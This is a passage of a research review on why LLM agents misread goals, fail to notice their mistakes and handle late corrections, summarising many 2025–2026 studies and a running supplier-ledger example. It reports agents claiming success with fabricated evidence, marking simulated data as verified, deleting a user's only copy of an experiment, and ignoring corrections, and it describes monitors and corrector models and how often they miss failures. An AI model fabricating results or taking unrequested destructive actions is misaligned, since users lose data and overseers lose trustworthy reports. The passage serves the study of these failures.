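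The process often starts when the agent writes its reading into a plan or a list of known facts. A plan to "resolve the £2,340 difference" no longer shows that the owner wrote "reconcile", or that the word has two meanings. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors behind 95 failed runs, nearly all by teams of agents answering research questions. The error typically entered about 18% of the way through. People had already marked the step they considered decisive in 88 of the runs. In 37 of these, the researchers placed the origin earlier, usually because the plan or fact sheet already contained the wrong assumption and the marked step only acted on it.

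When one agent plans and others do the work, the others may never see the original request. In 10 of the runs, a manager agent gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different one, and the team never saw the original. A checking agent on such a team can approve a sound solution to the wrong task.

Later steps then depend on the wrong reading. In an example from Wang, Bai and colleagues, a database agent builds a table early on without filtering out deleted records. It bases all its later analysis on that table, so every total is too high even if each later query is correct.

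Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, call this dependence "commitment" and define it as the share of an agent's actions so far that depend on the missing detail. The ledger agent's first three steps would have served either reading, so its commitment was zero. After step 6, three of its six actions depended on the guess, and commitment was one half. In their model, a clarification loses value as commitment grows:

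value of the answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − commitment)

The formula assumes that an agent can't undo what it has done, which is too strict if the owner kept a copy of the ledger. On one set of short tasks, though, agents succeeded 78% of the time when they learned the missing goal a tenth of the way through, 44% when they learned it halfway through, and 40% when they never learned it.

The record that the model rereads at each step also grows. The owner's request is still only one line of it, but the agent keeps adding references to "the difference to resolve" without marking them as guesses.

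Experiments suggest that a model's own mistakes can influence its later answers. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check these, and then asked for a new solution. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points, and on a number puzzle the new solutions resembled the wrong ones in structure. Open-weight models still did worse when the prompt stated that the earlier solution was wrong. Accuracy fell much less for the strongest models. On one set of competition maths problems, a single wrong solution cut GPT-5's accuracy from 88% to 82%, and that of the small model GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 19%.

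In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns, and edited the history so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. The more wrong totals the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were no more resistant, but models that reasoned before answering were unaffected.

Most current agents use models of that kind, so they can probably correct many slips by working the answer out again. A misread goal is harder to correct this way. If the ledger agent had added up both records again, it would have found the same £2,340 and the same reason to remove it. Neither experiment tested a misread goal, so their results can only suggest how the record of a run affects one.

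The agent may also fail to use evidence against its reading. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed in 68 of the 95 failed runs, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified. When agents did change their plans, they typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind the plan.

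None of these responses fully removed the error, but that was almost inevitable because the researchers looked only at failed runs and, in each one, followed an error that lasted until the failure. The agents repaired some other errors. A Claude model did all the labelling, and the researchers have not yet measured how well its labels agree with human labels.

An agent can settle on a reading without visible hesitation. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran an older Llama model ten times on each of 100 questions and compared its internal states across the runs. When the states were similar by step 4, the runs tended to have similar lengths, largely because they had retrieved similar evidence. Consistently wrong runs looked about as settled as correct ones, so a user who repeats a task to check the first result may get the same misreading.

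### Three moments in a failed run

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on timing. It covers agents that type commands into a terminal, on tasks from Terminal-Bench, where automated tests check the final state of the computer. Seven models, each in three harnesses, produced 1,794 usable runs on 89 tasks, of which 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for the runs. Two people then read each failed run independently, checked the draft and settled the final labels.

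The labels mark three moments. The table's last column gives an example in which GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository.

| Moment | What it marks | Median step | Website example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | The mistake that led to the eventual failure | 7 | 2 |
| Lock-in | The point after which the labellers saw no recovery | 12 | 6 |
| First visible sign | The first outward evidence of the error | about 16 | 23 |

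In the example, the command to enter the repository failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked. From step 6 it built the site in the wrong folder. It wrote many pages without an error until step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not a repository.

The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error typically came in roughly the first quarter of the run. More than a quarter of the failed runs never showed a visible sign, and the figure for the first visible sign excludes them. In some runs a sign appeared before lock-in, when the agent might still have recovered.

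### Why the recovery window is one step

The time between the decisive error and lock-in is the recovery window. Its median was one step, although the medians for the two moments are five steps apart. The figures are compatible because the run in the middle of one ranking need not be in the middle of the other. Three invented runs show how this works:

| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
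| A | step 2 | step 30 | 28 steps |
| B | step 7 | step 7 | 0 steps |
| C | step 11 | step 12 | 1 step |
| Median | step 7 | step 12 | 1 step |

The window varied widely around the median. In 39% of the real failed runs, the agent locked in at the same step as the error. Another 17% had a window of one or two steps, and 44% had three or more. In 239 runs, about a fifth of the total, the window was longer than ten steps. By this measure, an intervention a few steps after the error would have been too late for over half of the runs but in time for many others.

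### Which errors were misreadings

Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of the decisive errors to agents ignoring, forgetting or misinterpreting information that was available to them. Two causes in this group bear on misread goals:

- False premises caused 30.7% of the failures. The agent acted on an unchecked assumption about the task or its environment.
- Neglected requirements caused 14.9%. The agent ignored or forgot something that the task explicitly asked for.

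Most of the other failures came from a lack of knowledge (24.0%), poor execution of a reasonable strategy (8.8%) or an obstacle in the environment (8.8%).

Many false premises are not about the goal. In one run, a Gemini agent had to create a shared directory at a particular location. It tried to use `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights, and got an error saying the program was not found. The agent concluded that it lacked permission, although the error did not show this. It had understood the request, but because of this false belief it eventually built the directory inside its own home folder instead and set up the access rules there.

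The study doesn't report how many false premises concerned the goal itself, so adding the two percentages would not give a rate of misread goals. The tasks also have definite requirements that tests can check, unlike many everyday requests, so a similar study of vague requests might find more misreadings.

### What an observer could see during the run

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether another model could spot failures in progress. They cut 600 runs short at various points, half of them successful and half failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each partial run without knowing the outcome and judged whether it had passed lock-in. This monitor had only the task's name in one version of the test, and also had the task's main requirements in the other. The table shows its recall, the share of locked-in runs that it flagged.

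| Cause of the failure | Task name only | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected requirement | 3% | 22% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
| Capability gap | 12% | 30% |
| Environment | 38% | 42% |
| All causes | 18.2% | 28.8% |

When the monitor did not have the requirements, it missed nearly every failure in which the agent had neglected one. An agent that skips a requirement can do everything else well and give no sign of trouble. Problems with the environment tend to show up in the agent's behaviour, so the requirements did little to help the monitor catch them.

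The monitor raised false alarms on only 2% to 3% of the early parts of successful runs, so it was not simply flagging tasks that looked hard. When it flagged a run as locked in, it was right 82% of the time. But it flagged fewer than one failure in ten before lock-in, and even with the requirements it missed most failures.

Giving a monitor the requirements would probably help less when the request is unclear. The ledger's owner never wrote that the entries should stay unchanged, so a monitor with the full request would still have lacked that detail. It could have flagged "reconcile" as ambiguous but could not have determined which reading was wrong.

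### What agents did after lock-in

Agents seldom stopped after passing the point of no observed recovery. Zhao and colleagues sorted the failed runs by what the agent did for most of its remaining steps, and they counted all steps after lock-in as wasted.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
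| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents wasted the most work when they tried to repair the wrong problem. They recognised that something was wrong but misdiagnosed the cause, then made one plausible repair after another. An agent with a misread goal can do the same when it meets an obstacle. If the ledger agent had ended with a difference of £270, it would probably have looked for another entry to change, because it would have mistaken the difference for the problem.

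Fabrication was more common than it appears in the table, because it often accompanied other behaviour. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success based on invented evidence. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after lock-in, so it was usually a response to an earlier failure. The ledger agent had no need to invent a result, because its final difference really was zero.

### How final lock-in is

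In *Failure as a Process*, "unrecoverable" means only that the labellers saw no recovery in that run. Every failed run ends without recovery, so each one has a lock-in point in hindsight. Zhao and colleagues explicitly say that recovery might still have been possible. The same agent might have recovered with more steps, a different random choice or a message from the user.

Among the successful runs, 71% included at least one error that the agent overcame, typically within five steps. Failed attempts at recovery lasted a median of 12 steps. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed runs, where only responses before lock-in were counted. Responding probably helped, though some errors may have been easier to fix.

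The models also limit how far the results apply. All seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025, and no combination of model and harness passed more than 45% of the tasks. Newer agents can complete much longer tasks, so the median of seven steps may be a poor guide to when they go wrong.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether a run could still recover. The researchers took 47 failed runs by a Qwen coding agent, on tasks that it sometimes solved. For selected steps in each run, they rebuilt the exact state of the computer and let the agent continue from there many times. They used the share of continuations that succeeded to estimate the agent's chance of success at that step. They defined the decisive step as the one with the largest drop in this chance, and the point of no return as the step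 from which they could be reasonably confident that the chance stayed below 15%.

The decisive step typically came 28% of the way through the run, and the point of no return followed a median of six steps later. In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came at or before the agent's first code edit. It was usually an ordinary read or search. In one run, a file search turned the agent's attention to the wrong part of the program, and the number of successful continuations fell from nine of 32 to none of 32. The four runs that the researchers read closely suggest that a run usually goes wrong when the agent adopts a wrong diagnosis, before it has changed anything.

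This supports the finding that failures start early but casts doubt on the exact steps that labellers choose. Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each failed run, and only seven of 188 answers named the decisive step. A human labeller also often chose steps where the chance of success had not fallen. Zhao and colleagues asked a slightly different question and had two people check every failed run, but they too chose the decisive error in hindsight. Their medians are therefore better evidence of a general pattern than of exactly when a typical run went wrong.

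Many runs may have no moment when a wrong reading becomes fixed. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over several steps, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. Part of the decline came from the agent running out of its 100 allowed steps, which is a different problem from being unable to abandon a wrong idea.

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, found evidence that runs fail through a gradual drift that reinforces itself, and rejects the idea that one wrong tool call early in a run decides the outcome. Lee measured how closely agents kept to a standard course of tool calls for each task. Runs that later succeeded and runs that later failed did not differ significantly on this measure at 10%, 25% or even 50% of the way through.

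This result is still compatible with an early misreading, because an agent can adopt a wrong goal before it makes a wrong call. The ledger agent wrote "to resolve" at step 2, but until step 4 it made the same tool calls as an agent preparing a list of discrepancies would have, opening the same files and matching the same payments.

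## Why the agent's own checks do not reveal the mistake

The ledger agent took the zero difference at step 6 to mean that the task was finished. But the agent's own edits had produced the zero, and they would have done so whether the owner wanted a corrected ledger or a list of discrepancies. The agent therefore couldn't use the zero to tell which one the owner wanted.

Much of the feedback an agent gets shows whether an action worked, but rarely whether the user wanted it. For example, a file system confirms that it saved a file, or a website shows a booking number.

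### What a successful check is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule makes the point precise. Suppose an agent is deciding between two readings of a request, A and B. The rule gives

odds of A over B after the feedback = odds before × (probability of the feedback if A is right ÷ probability of the feedback if B is right)

Both probabilities take the agent's actions as given. If they are equal, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they were.

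Suppose the ledger agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the owner wants the ledger corrected and a 20% chance that the owner wants a list, so the odds are 4 to 1. After the edits in steps 4 and 5, the totals are certain to match under either reading, so seeing them match leaves the odds at 4 × (1 ÷ 1) = 4. The agent could check the totals ten more times and the chance that it had done the wrong task would still be 20%. The matching totals are strong evidence that the edits worked, but the agent would be wrong to count them as evidence that the owner wanted the edits.

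The calculation assumes that the agent has both readings in mind. An agent that never thought of the list gives that reading a probability of zero, which stays zero whatever it is multiplied by. Evidence can't count in that reading's favour until the agent thinks of it, perhaps by going back to the request.

The argument covers only feedback that would be the same under both readings. An agent's findings can also be evidence of what the user wants. At step 3 the ledger agent found an unexplained £380 payment, which an owner would probably want to hear about. The matching totals at step 6 did not show that payment.

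### Checks built from the same misreading

Coding agents often write tests for their own programs. Suppose a user asks for invoices "rounded to the nearest pound". Three items at £10.40 come to £30 if the program rounds each item, but £31 if it rounds the total of £31.20. An agent that wrongly assumes the user means each item will write a program that returns £30 and a test that checks for £30. The test passes, and although it would catch a coding error, such as rounding every item up and returning £33, it can't catch the misreading, because the agent based both the program and the test on it.

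In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a version of this problem while building a test of how agents recover from errors in desktop software. To create automatic checks for long tasks, they started from 135 shorter tasks for which a model had already written a final check. In 76 of these, the check used only values that the run itself had computed, so it would accept a run whose figures were wrong but agreed with one another.

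The researchers therefore replaced most of the computed values with known correct ones, and also compared each run's results with a reference answer. To test these improved checks, they altered values partway through the tasks, for example by shifting a date by a week or leaving out a fee. The checks caught at least half of the alterations in 327 of 417 candidate tasks. Without the correct values and the reference answer, they did so in only three. The alterations were wrong values, not misread goals, but a check that takes its expectations from the run can miss either kind of mistake.

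### Feedback that does carry information about the goal

Some feedback depends on what the user wants. If the user had supplied a test that expects £31, the agent's program would fail it, and the failure would point to the rounding rule the user had in mind. The agent's reading of the task wouldn't affect the test, because the user would have written it from the intended goal.

Existing data can help in the same way. Suppose the ledger agent finds last month's reconciliation in the folder, and it is a list of discrepancies. Say there is a 90% chance of finding such a file if the owner wants a list this month, and a 10% chance if the owner wants corrections. The chance that the owner wants a list then rises from 20% to

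(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or about 69%

One file has reversed the agent's best guess, which balanced totals could not do, however many there were. A written policy that only the bookkeeper may change entries would also be evidence against editing the ledger.

An error such as "file not found" concerns the agent's action and normally has no bearing on the goal. But if the accounting software rejected an edit because March was already closed, the agent would have some reason to doubt that the owner had asked for edits. An agent intent on making the totals match could still treat the closed month as an obstacle and look for a way to reopen it, just as a coding agent could make the user's failing test pass by changing £31 to £30.

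### What agents do after their first mistake

No study isolates feedback of this kind, but several show how often agents notice their mistakes in general. The largest, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), examines 2,518 runs by models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The agent worked in a computer terminal in 1,851 runs, repaired software in 565, and analysed biological data in 102. The researchers also turned part of this collection into a benchmark called TRAVERSE.

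Two people independently looked for the first mistake in every run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake only if it changed something, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from a solution. The annotators identified a first mistake in 1,122 runs. In those runs:

- The agent failed to solve the task 69.5% of the time.
- It never acknowledged the mistake in its visible reasoning 38.5% of the time.
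- It kept acting without correcting the mistake 72.6% of the time.

All three happened together in 13.7% of the runs. Agents usually noticed a mistake because the environment had returned an error. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

The percentages leave out 588 runs that failed without a clear turning point, about 43% of all failures. Rahman and colleagues also describe the figures on recovery and noticing as directional, because the samples are smaller than for their other results, and a model judged whether each agent had noticed.

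Mistakes tended to cluster. In software repair, a step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% after a wrong one. In terminal work, the rates were 5% and 58%. Some of this is probably because hard tasks produce many mistakes, but it is also consistent with agents building on errors they have not corrected.

### Why software agents recovered more often

Software repair agents did not notice 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task in 72% of those runs. Terminal agents, whose work the paper calls "computer use", usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks.

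Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A software project often comes with tests, so a mistake can cause a visible failure, and the agent can keep changing the code until the tests pass. Many terminal tasks provide no comparable feedback. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not vary the feedback on a fixed set of tasks, and the terminal tasks may have been harder.

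If the explanation is right, software agents did well partly because people who knew what the program should do had written tests that reflected that goal. An agent that starts a new program from a one-line request has only the tests it writes itself, so the 72% is a poor guide to how well it would do after misreading the request.

Noticing a mistake made little difference to whether agents solved the task. Terminal agents solved 18% of the tasks where they noticed a mistake and 16% of those where they didn't, and in software repair the two rates were equal.

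### Runs that end without a sign of failure

Most failed runs in software repair and terminal work ended on a step that the annotators had labelled correct. The share is 84.1% in the paper's text and 83.5% in its chart, which also gives separate figures of 70.7% for software repair and 87.6% for terminal work.

These percentages probably overstate how convincing the endings were. A step counted as a mistake only if it changed something, so a failed run that ended by displaying a file would automatically end on a "correct" step. Still, someone who looked only at the end of these runs would seldom have seen what went wrong.

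An agent may pass an independent test and still do something the user would never have wanted. In one run that counted as solved, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The test covered only the project. The researchers' audit of the whole collection flagged 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, and in 97% of cases the agent did not acknowledge any risk. More than half were on steps the annotators had labelled correct.

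### Whether another model can find the mistake

Separate models also had trouble finding the agent's mistake. Rahman and colleagues gave six models the task and the full run, and asked each to identify the step where the first mistake occurred. On software repair, the best score was 26.8%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 7.2%. On terminal work, the best was 32.3%, by GPT-5.5. The models often chose a step close to the mistake. Counting any answer within three steps as correct raised GPT-5.5's software repair score from 21.9% to 48.7%.

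Deciding whether a run contained a mistake was easier than locating it, but the models made different kinds of errors. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the faulty software runs, but about two in five of its warnings were false alarms. Opus 4.6 flagged only 32% of the faulty runs. A four-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on labelled mistakes located errors better than these much larger models, so the weakness isn't inherent in language models.

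All these judges could read the task description. That may not be enough to catch a misread goal, because the agent may have misread that same description. As with the monitor that Zhao and colleagues tested, the requirements help a judge only with what the user wrote down.

### What TRAVERSE cannot show about misread goals

The researchers drew up 88 categories of mistake in ten families, and a model then labelled the mistakes. One category, "misread the goal", covers agents that misunderstood what the task required. It belongs to the reasoning family, which accounts for 10.8% of the 6,967 mistakes.

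Two models labelled the mistakes so that the researchers could compare their answers. The models agreed poorly on the exact category, with a kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed better on the broad families, with a kappa of 0.66, so the researchers draw conclusions only at that level. The researchers do not report how often agents recovered from mistakes in any single category.

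Another category, "didn't seek clarification", was for agents that guess wrongly about an ambiguous instruction when they should have asked. The labelling model never used it. That is weak evidence that agents ask when they should, because the benchmarks have fairly definite requirements and normally no user to ask. The definition of a mistake also makes this label less likely, since choosing the wrong reading of an ambiguous request may not be a mistake on the evidence available at the time. By that definition, some of the ledger agent's edits might have counted as correct steps.

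### How long errors stay hidden in desktop work

In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu and colleagues measured how long agents' errors took to become explicit. They combined short tasks into longer ones, so that a later task needed a result from an earlier one, such as a figure from a tax return. Six agents attempted them in a simulated office with up to 17 applications. In the 619 failed runs that people annotated, the error took a median of 17 steps to become explicit. It became explicit in 602 of those runs, but in 60% of the 602 there was no explicit evidence of it until the final step.

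In one case, an agent had to create five events in a company's shared calendar and invite colleagues. It used the computer's own calendar instead. All five events appeared on the screen, much as they would have in the shared calendar, but no colleague received an invitation. In another case, an agent needed the wage from the most recent tax return. It could see returns for 2024 and 2023 but opened the one for 2023.

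The annotators attributed 3.9% of the failures, or about 24 runs, to misunderstanding the task's objective, and another 8.1% to working on the wrong scope, as with the tax return. They classed the calendar case as selecting the wrong screen element, although the agent also produced the wrong deliverable, so the 3.9% may understate the share of failures in which agents pursued the wrong goal.

The researchers then tested whether agents could recover. They put each agent back into its own failed runs, at points up to 25 steps after the original mistake, and let it continue without a warning. Each of the 2,250 starting points counted as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The highest completion rate for any agent at any distance from the mistake was still only 25.5%, by GPT-5.5. The highest rate of recognising a problem in the earlier work was 44%, by Claude Opus 4.8. Both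 rates come from small samples, since only 69 of the starting points came from GPT-5.5's failures and 139 from Opus's, spread over six distances.

Again, recognising the problem helped only a little. On average, agents completed 15.6% of the attempts in which they recognised it and 12.2% of those in which they did not. They often noticed a problem but left the affected data unchanged or repaired only part of it.

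Ability on ordinary tasks was also a poor predictor of whether an agent would recognise its own errors. Kimi-K3 solved 67% of the original short tasks from a fresh start, but recognised at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs. These tests are harder than everyday recovery because each one begins from a run the same agent had already failed.

### Many ordinary errors do get corrected

Agents can correct their own errors. The best evidence is ReInBench, a dataset of 1,403 errors from 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) introduced the dataset and reports that agents corrected 725 of the errors (52%) without outside help. The rate was 54.8% on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. Half of the timed corrections took at most two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks.

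In one typical error, an agent searching for flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It recognised the problem at the next step and soon returned to the airline's site. Where the researchers could tell when an agent recognised its error, it usually did so about one step after the error began. Such errors were easy to see because the screen changed in a way the agent did not expect, but a misread goal often produces no such feedback.

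Agents also got past 172 of the errors without any sign of having recognised them. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages, learn nothing, and then choose the right product.

Agents completed 60% of tasks when they corrected every error that annotators had found in the run, compared with 21% when they corrected none. Correcting only some errors was no better than correcting none. Duan and colleagues do not report why the other 40% of fully corrected runs failed.

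Their definition of an error includes misinterpreted requirements, so the 725 corrections may include some corrections of misread goals, but they do not give separate rates for different types of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 66% of its desktop errors, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 46%, which suggests that ordinary self-correction improves as models become more capable.

### Whether anyone has measured recovery from a misread goal

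None of these three studies gives a recovery rate for misread goals. The closest figure comes from *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents in everyday use at Meta. A second model periodically read each agent's run and inserted a correction into the conversation when it detected a problem. One type of problem was "specification drift", in which the agent ignored the user's instructions or made changes the user had not requested. Agents recovered after a single correction in 1,429 of 1,627 such cases (87.8%).

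The four studies define recovery so differently that their percentages can't be compared directly:

| Study | What happened first | What counts as recovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | The first mistake in a run | The agent solves the whole task | 30.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | A mistake that had already led to failure | The agent solves the whole task in one of three attempts | 25.5% at best |
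| Duan and colleagues | Any error the annotators found | The agent removes that error | 52% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Drift from instructions, then an outside correction | The drift stops and the work advances over the next 15 steps | 87.8% |

The 87.8% recovery rate also overstates what the corrections achieved, because some agents would have recovered anyway. Nanda and colleagues found that some corrections arrived after the agent had already fixed the problem. In a separate comparison, the second model detected problems of any type in 18.6% of its checks when it only monitored the agent, and in 15.1% when it also sent corrections. This improvement is much smaller than the recovery rate suggests.

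Drift from explicit instructions is also easier to correct than a misreading of an unclear request. In one of their examples, a user had named the tool to use for a code review. The agent began reviewing the code by hand, and the second model only had to remind it of the instruction. A second model that had only the ledger owner's request could have misread it the same way the agent did.

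## What happens when the user corrects the agent later

Suppose the owner of the supplier ledger reads the agent's report and replies, "I wanted a list of the differences. I didn't want you to change anything." The agent now has information that its own checks could not supply. To repair the mistake, it has to drop the old goal, restore the entries it changed and then write the list. But the owner has to notice the problem first, and the agent may not be able to undo some actions, such as a payment to a supplier.

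### Users who let a wrong reading stand

Most visible repairs in real coding sessions came after a developer objected, so an agent whose user says nothing will probably keep its first interpretation of the task. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for realistic kinds of user who make agents fail. One model played the user from a written description of how to behave. Another model read the conversations and rewrote the description to make the agent fail more often. Filters rejected descriptions in which the user lied, abandoned the task or refused to answer a direct question.

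On new tasks, the resulting users lowered GPT-5.4's average score in all 12 settings, by 6 to 34 percentage points. The median drop across seven agents and four types of task was 23 points. One behaviour that emerged was "uncorrected assumptions", where the user lets a wrong inference or half-finished work stand.

In one conversation, the user wanted a program that describes the wind. The agent asked about units, thresholds and phrasing in a single message. The user replied only that the units weren't specified and that a simple phrase would do. The agent invented thresholds and submitted the program. For a temperature of 10 and a wind speed of 3, it returned "freezing with a light breeze" instead of "cold and gentle". The benchmark's usual, more cooperative user gave the thresholds when asked, and the agent got the program right.

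The drops in score were measured for whole personalities, so they don't show how much harm comes from failing to correct an assumption. They also depend on which model plays the user. On telephone-support tasks, GPT-5.4's score fell by 25 points in the original test but by only 4 to 5 points when other models played the same user. Because Xie and colleagues were looking for difficult users, the results don't show how agents do with typical ones.

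### Details that arrive one at a time

Even when the user supplies the missing information, the agent may not use it well. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, such as writing code and solving maths problems. In one maths problem, the first piece was the question of how long it would be before Jay was ready for a snowball fight. Later pieces added that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two every 15 minutes to melting. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. The model could answer at any point, and the conversation ended when it got the answer right or the user had nothing left to reveal.

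Across 15 models, average performance was 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages than when it arrived complete. Models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in one message, so splitting up the wording was not the main cause of the drop. The models also became much less consistent, with the gap between good and bad runs on the same task more than doubling. Their best results fell by only 16%.

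Laban and colleagues attribute much of the loss to models answering too early. The models filled gaps with assumptions, wrote a full solution, and then relied on it too heavily when new details arrived. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) blame a gap in understanding between user and model rather than a lack of ability. The two explanations are compatible, since a model that answers early has to guess what the user means.

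Translation was an exception. Two GPT models did about as well when the user supplied a document two sentences at a time as when they received it all at once, probably because later sentences rarely change how to translate earlier ones. A corrected goal can affect everything the agent has done so far, so it is likely to be much harder to handle. But the simulated user only added details and never told the model that it had misunderstood, so a direct objection might work better.

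### Whether newer models still lose track

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested newer models with users who both added details and changed what they wanted. The table shows GPT-5.5's accuracy. In each row after the first, the user made every listed kind of change twice, and the conversation ended with the same task as in the first row.

| What happened in the conversation | Maths | Database queries | Search | Coding |
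|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user gave the full request at once | 99% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| The user added missing details | 96% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| The user revised details | 97% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| The user switched to a related task | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All three | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

GPT-5.5 handled revised details well, losing at most four percentage points. It lost far more in maths and database queries when the user switched tasks. There were only 50 coding tasks, so a four-point difference in coding amounts to two tasks.

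A correction to a misread goal can resemble either kind of change. If the ledger agent had reconciled March when the owner wanted April, the owner would only need to revise a detail. Asking for a list instead of a corrected ledger is closer to switching tasks, because the agent has to produce something different from the same records. The comparison is loose because the users in the experiment moved on from an earlier task without saying the agent had misunderstood it.

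Part of the difficulty is working out what the user now wants. Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to state the user's current aim after each message in the maths conversations. It was right 96% of the time after the user had revised details twice, but 82% of the time after the user had switched tasks twice.

Some agents also ran out of tool calls. With all three kinds of change, GPT-5.1's coding score fell from 72% to zero because it used up its allowance, mostly by exploring the code. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell only from 86% to 84%. So the problem persisted in 2026, but its size varied greatly between models and tasks. GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model, and its current models may lose less.

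These conversations mostly tested the final answer. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) studies agents that navigate websites and have already changed something by the time the user interrupts. It reports that strong models still have difficulty handling such interruptions effectively and efficiently.

### How late a correction can arrive

Gulati and colleagues measured the effect of timing in more than 6,000 runs. They removed information from 84 task descriptions, then supplied it at set points while the agent worked, in messages that began with phrases like "By the way, I should have mentioned". The agents could not ask for it sooner. The table shows how often they succeeded in at least one of three runs when the missing information concerned the goal. The first column shows when the information arrived, as a percentage of the typical length of a run with complete instructions.

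| When the agent learned the goal | Short tool-use tasks (MCP-Atlas) | Programming tasks (SWE-Bench Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 86% |
| 30% | 50% | 81% |
| 50% | 44% | 67% |
| 70% | 39% | 81% |
| 90% | 39% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 46% |

On the short tasks, a correction lost most of its value within the first third of the run and was useless by the 70% mark. On the programming tasks, agents that learned the goal very late still did far better than those that never learned it. Gulati and colleagues write in their abstract that any clarification after the midpoint does worse than none, but their programming results contradict this.

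They suggest that the short tasks usually have one correct approach, so a wrong start wastes most of the run. Code may also be easier to repair, because an agent can rewrite a function without reversing anything outside the project. The figures are rough because each column covers only about 20 combinations of task and model, which probably explains why success on the programming tasks dips at 50% and then rises.

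When a correction comes late, the agent has wasted work even if it recovers. On the programming tasks, agents that learned the missing information 10% of the way through had taken an average of 0.7 actions that a fully informed agent did not take. At 90%, the average was 10.4, though the agents may have learned something useful from some of those actions.

Agents that could ask questions didn't ask early enough to avoid this. In a separate set of 300 sessions on office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

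### How agents respond to a correction

Wink, a system at Meta in which a second model corrects coding agents as they work, provides the best evidence on whether agents accept corrections. In about 43,000 coding runs over five weeks, Nanda and colleagues found that agents failed to follow instructions in 16% of runs and made unrequested changes in 7%, with some runs having both problems. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions in 13% of runs, compared with 19% for Sonnet 4.5.

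Each correction covers what the agent should do and what it should avoid. It appears inside system-reminder tags, and the developer doesn't see it.

Nanda and colleagues report that, across all types of problem, agents recovered in 91% of the runs with a single correction. This figure leaves out runs with several corrections, so it doesn't measure how often one correction is enough. Of the 3,042 runs in which the agent drifted from its instructions, the agent recovered after one correction in 47% and after more than one in another 37%. Some of the later corrections may have dealt with new problems.

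The researchers also read a sample of runs in which the agent did not recover. The agent ignored the correction in 37% of them and stopped work too early in 22%. Another 19% failed because of faults in the tools or the code editor. The sample covers all types of problem, so the 37% figure might not hold for corrections to the agent's goal.

Some agents responded to a correction by ending their turn and asking the user what to do. Nanda and colleagues consider this a drawback because it takes up the user's time. But asking may be the best response when an agent has misread an unclear request, since Wink's second model also has to infer the user's goal.

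In a 15-day live trial, Wink's automatic corrections reduced the number of times per session that engineers had to step in by 4.2%, so people still did nearly as much correcting as before.

### Undoing the wrong work

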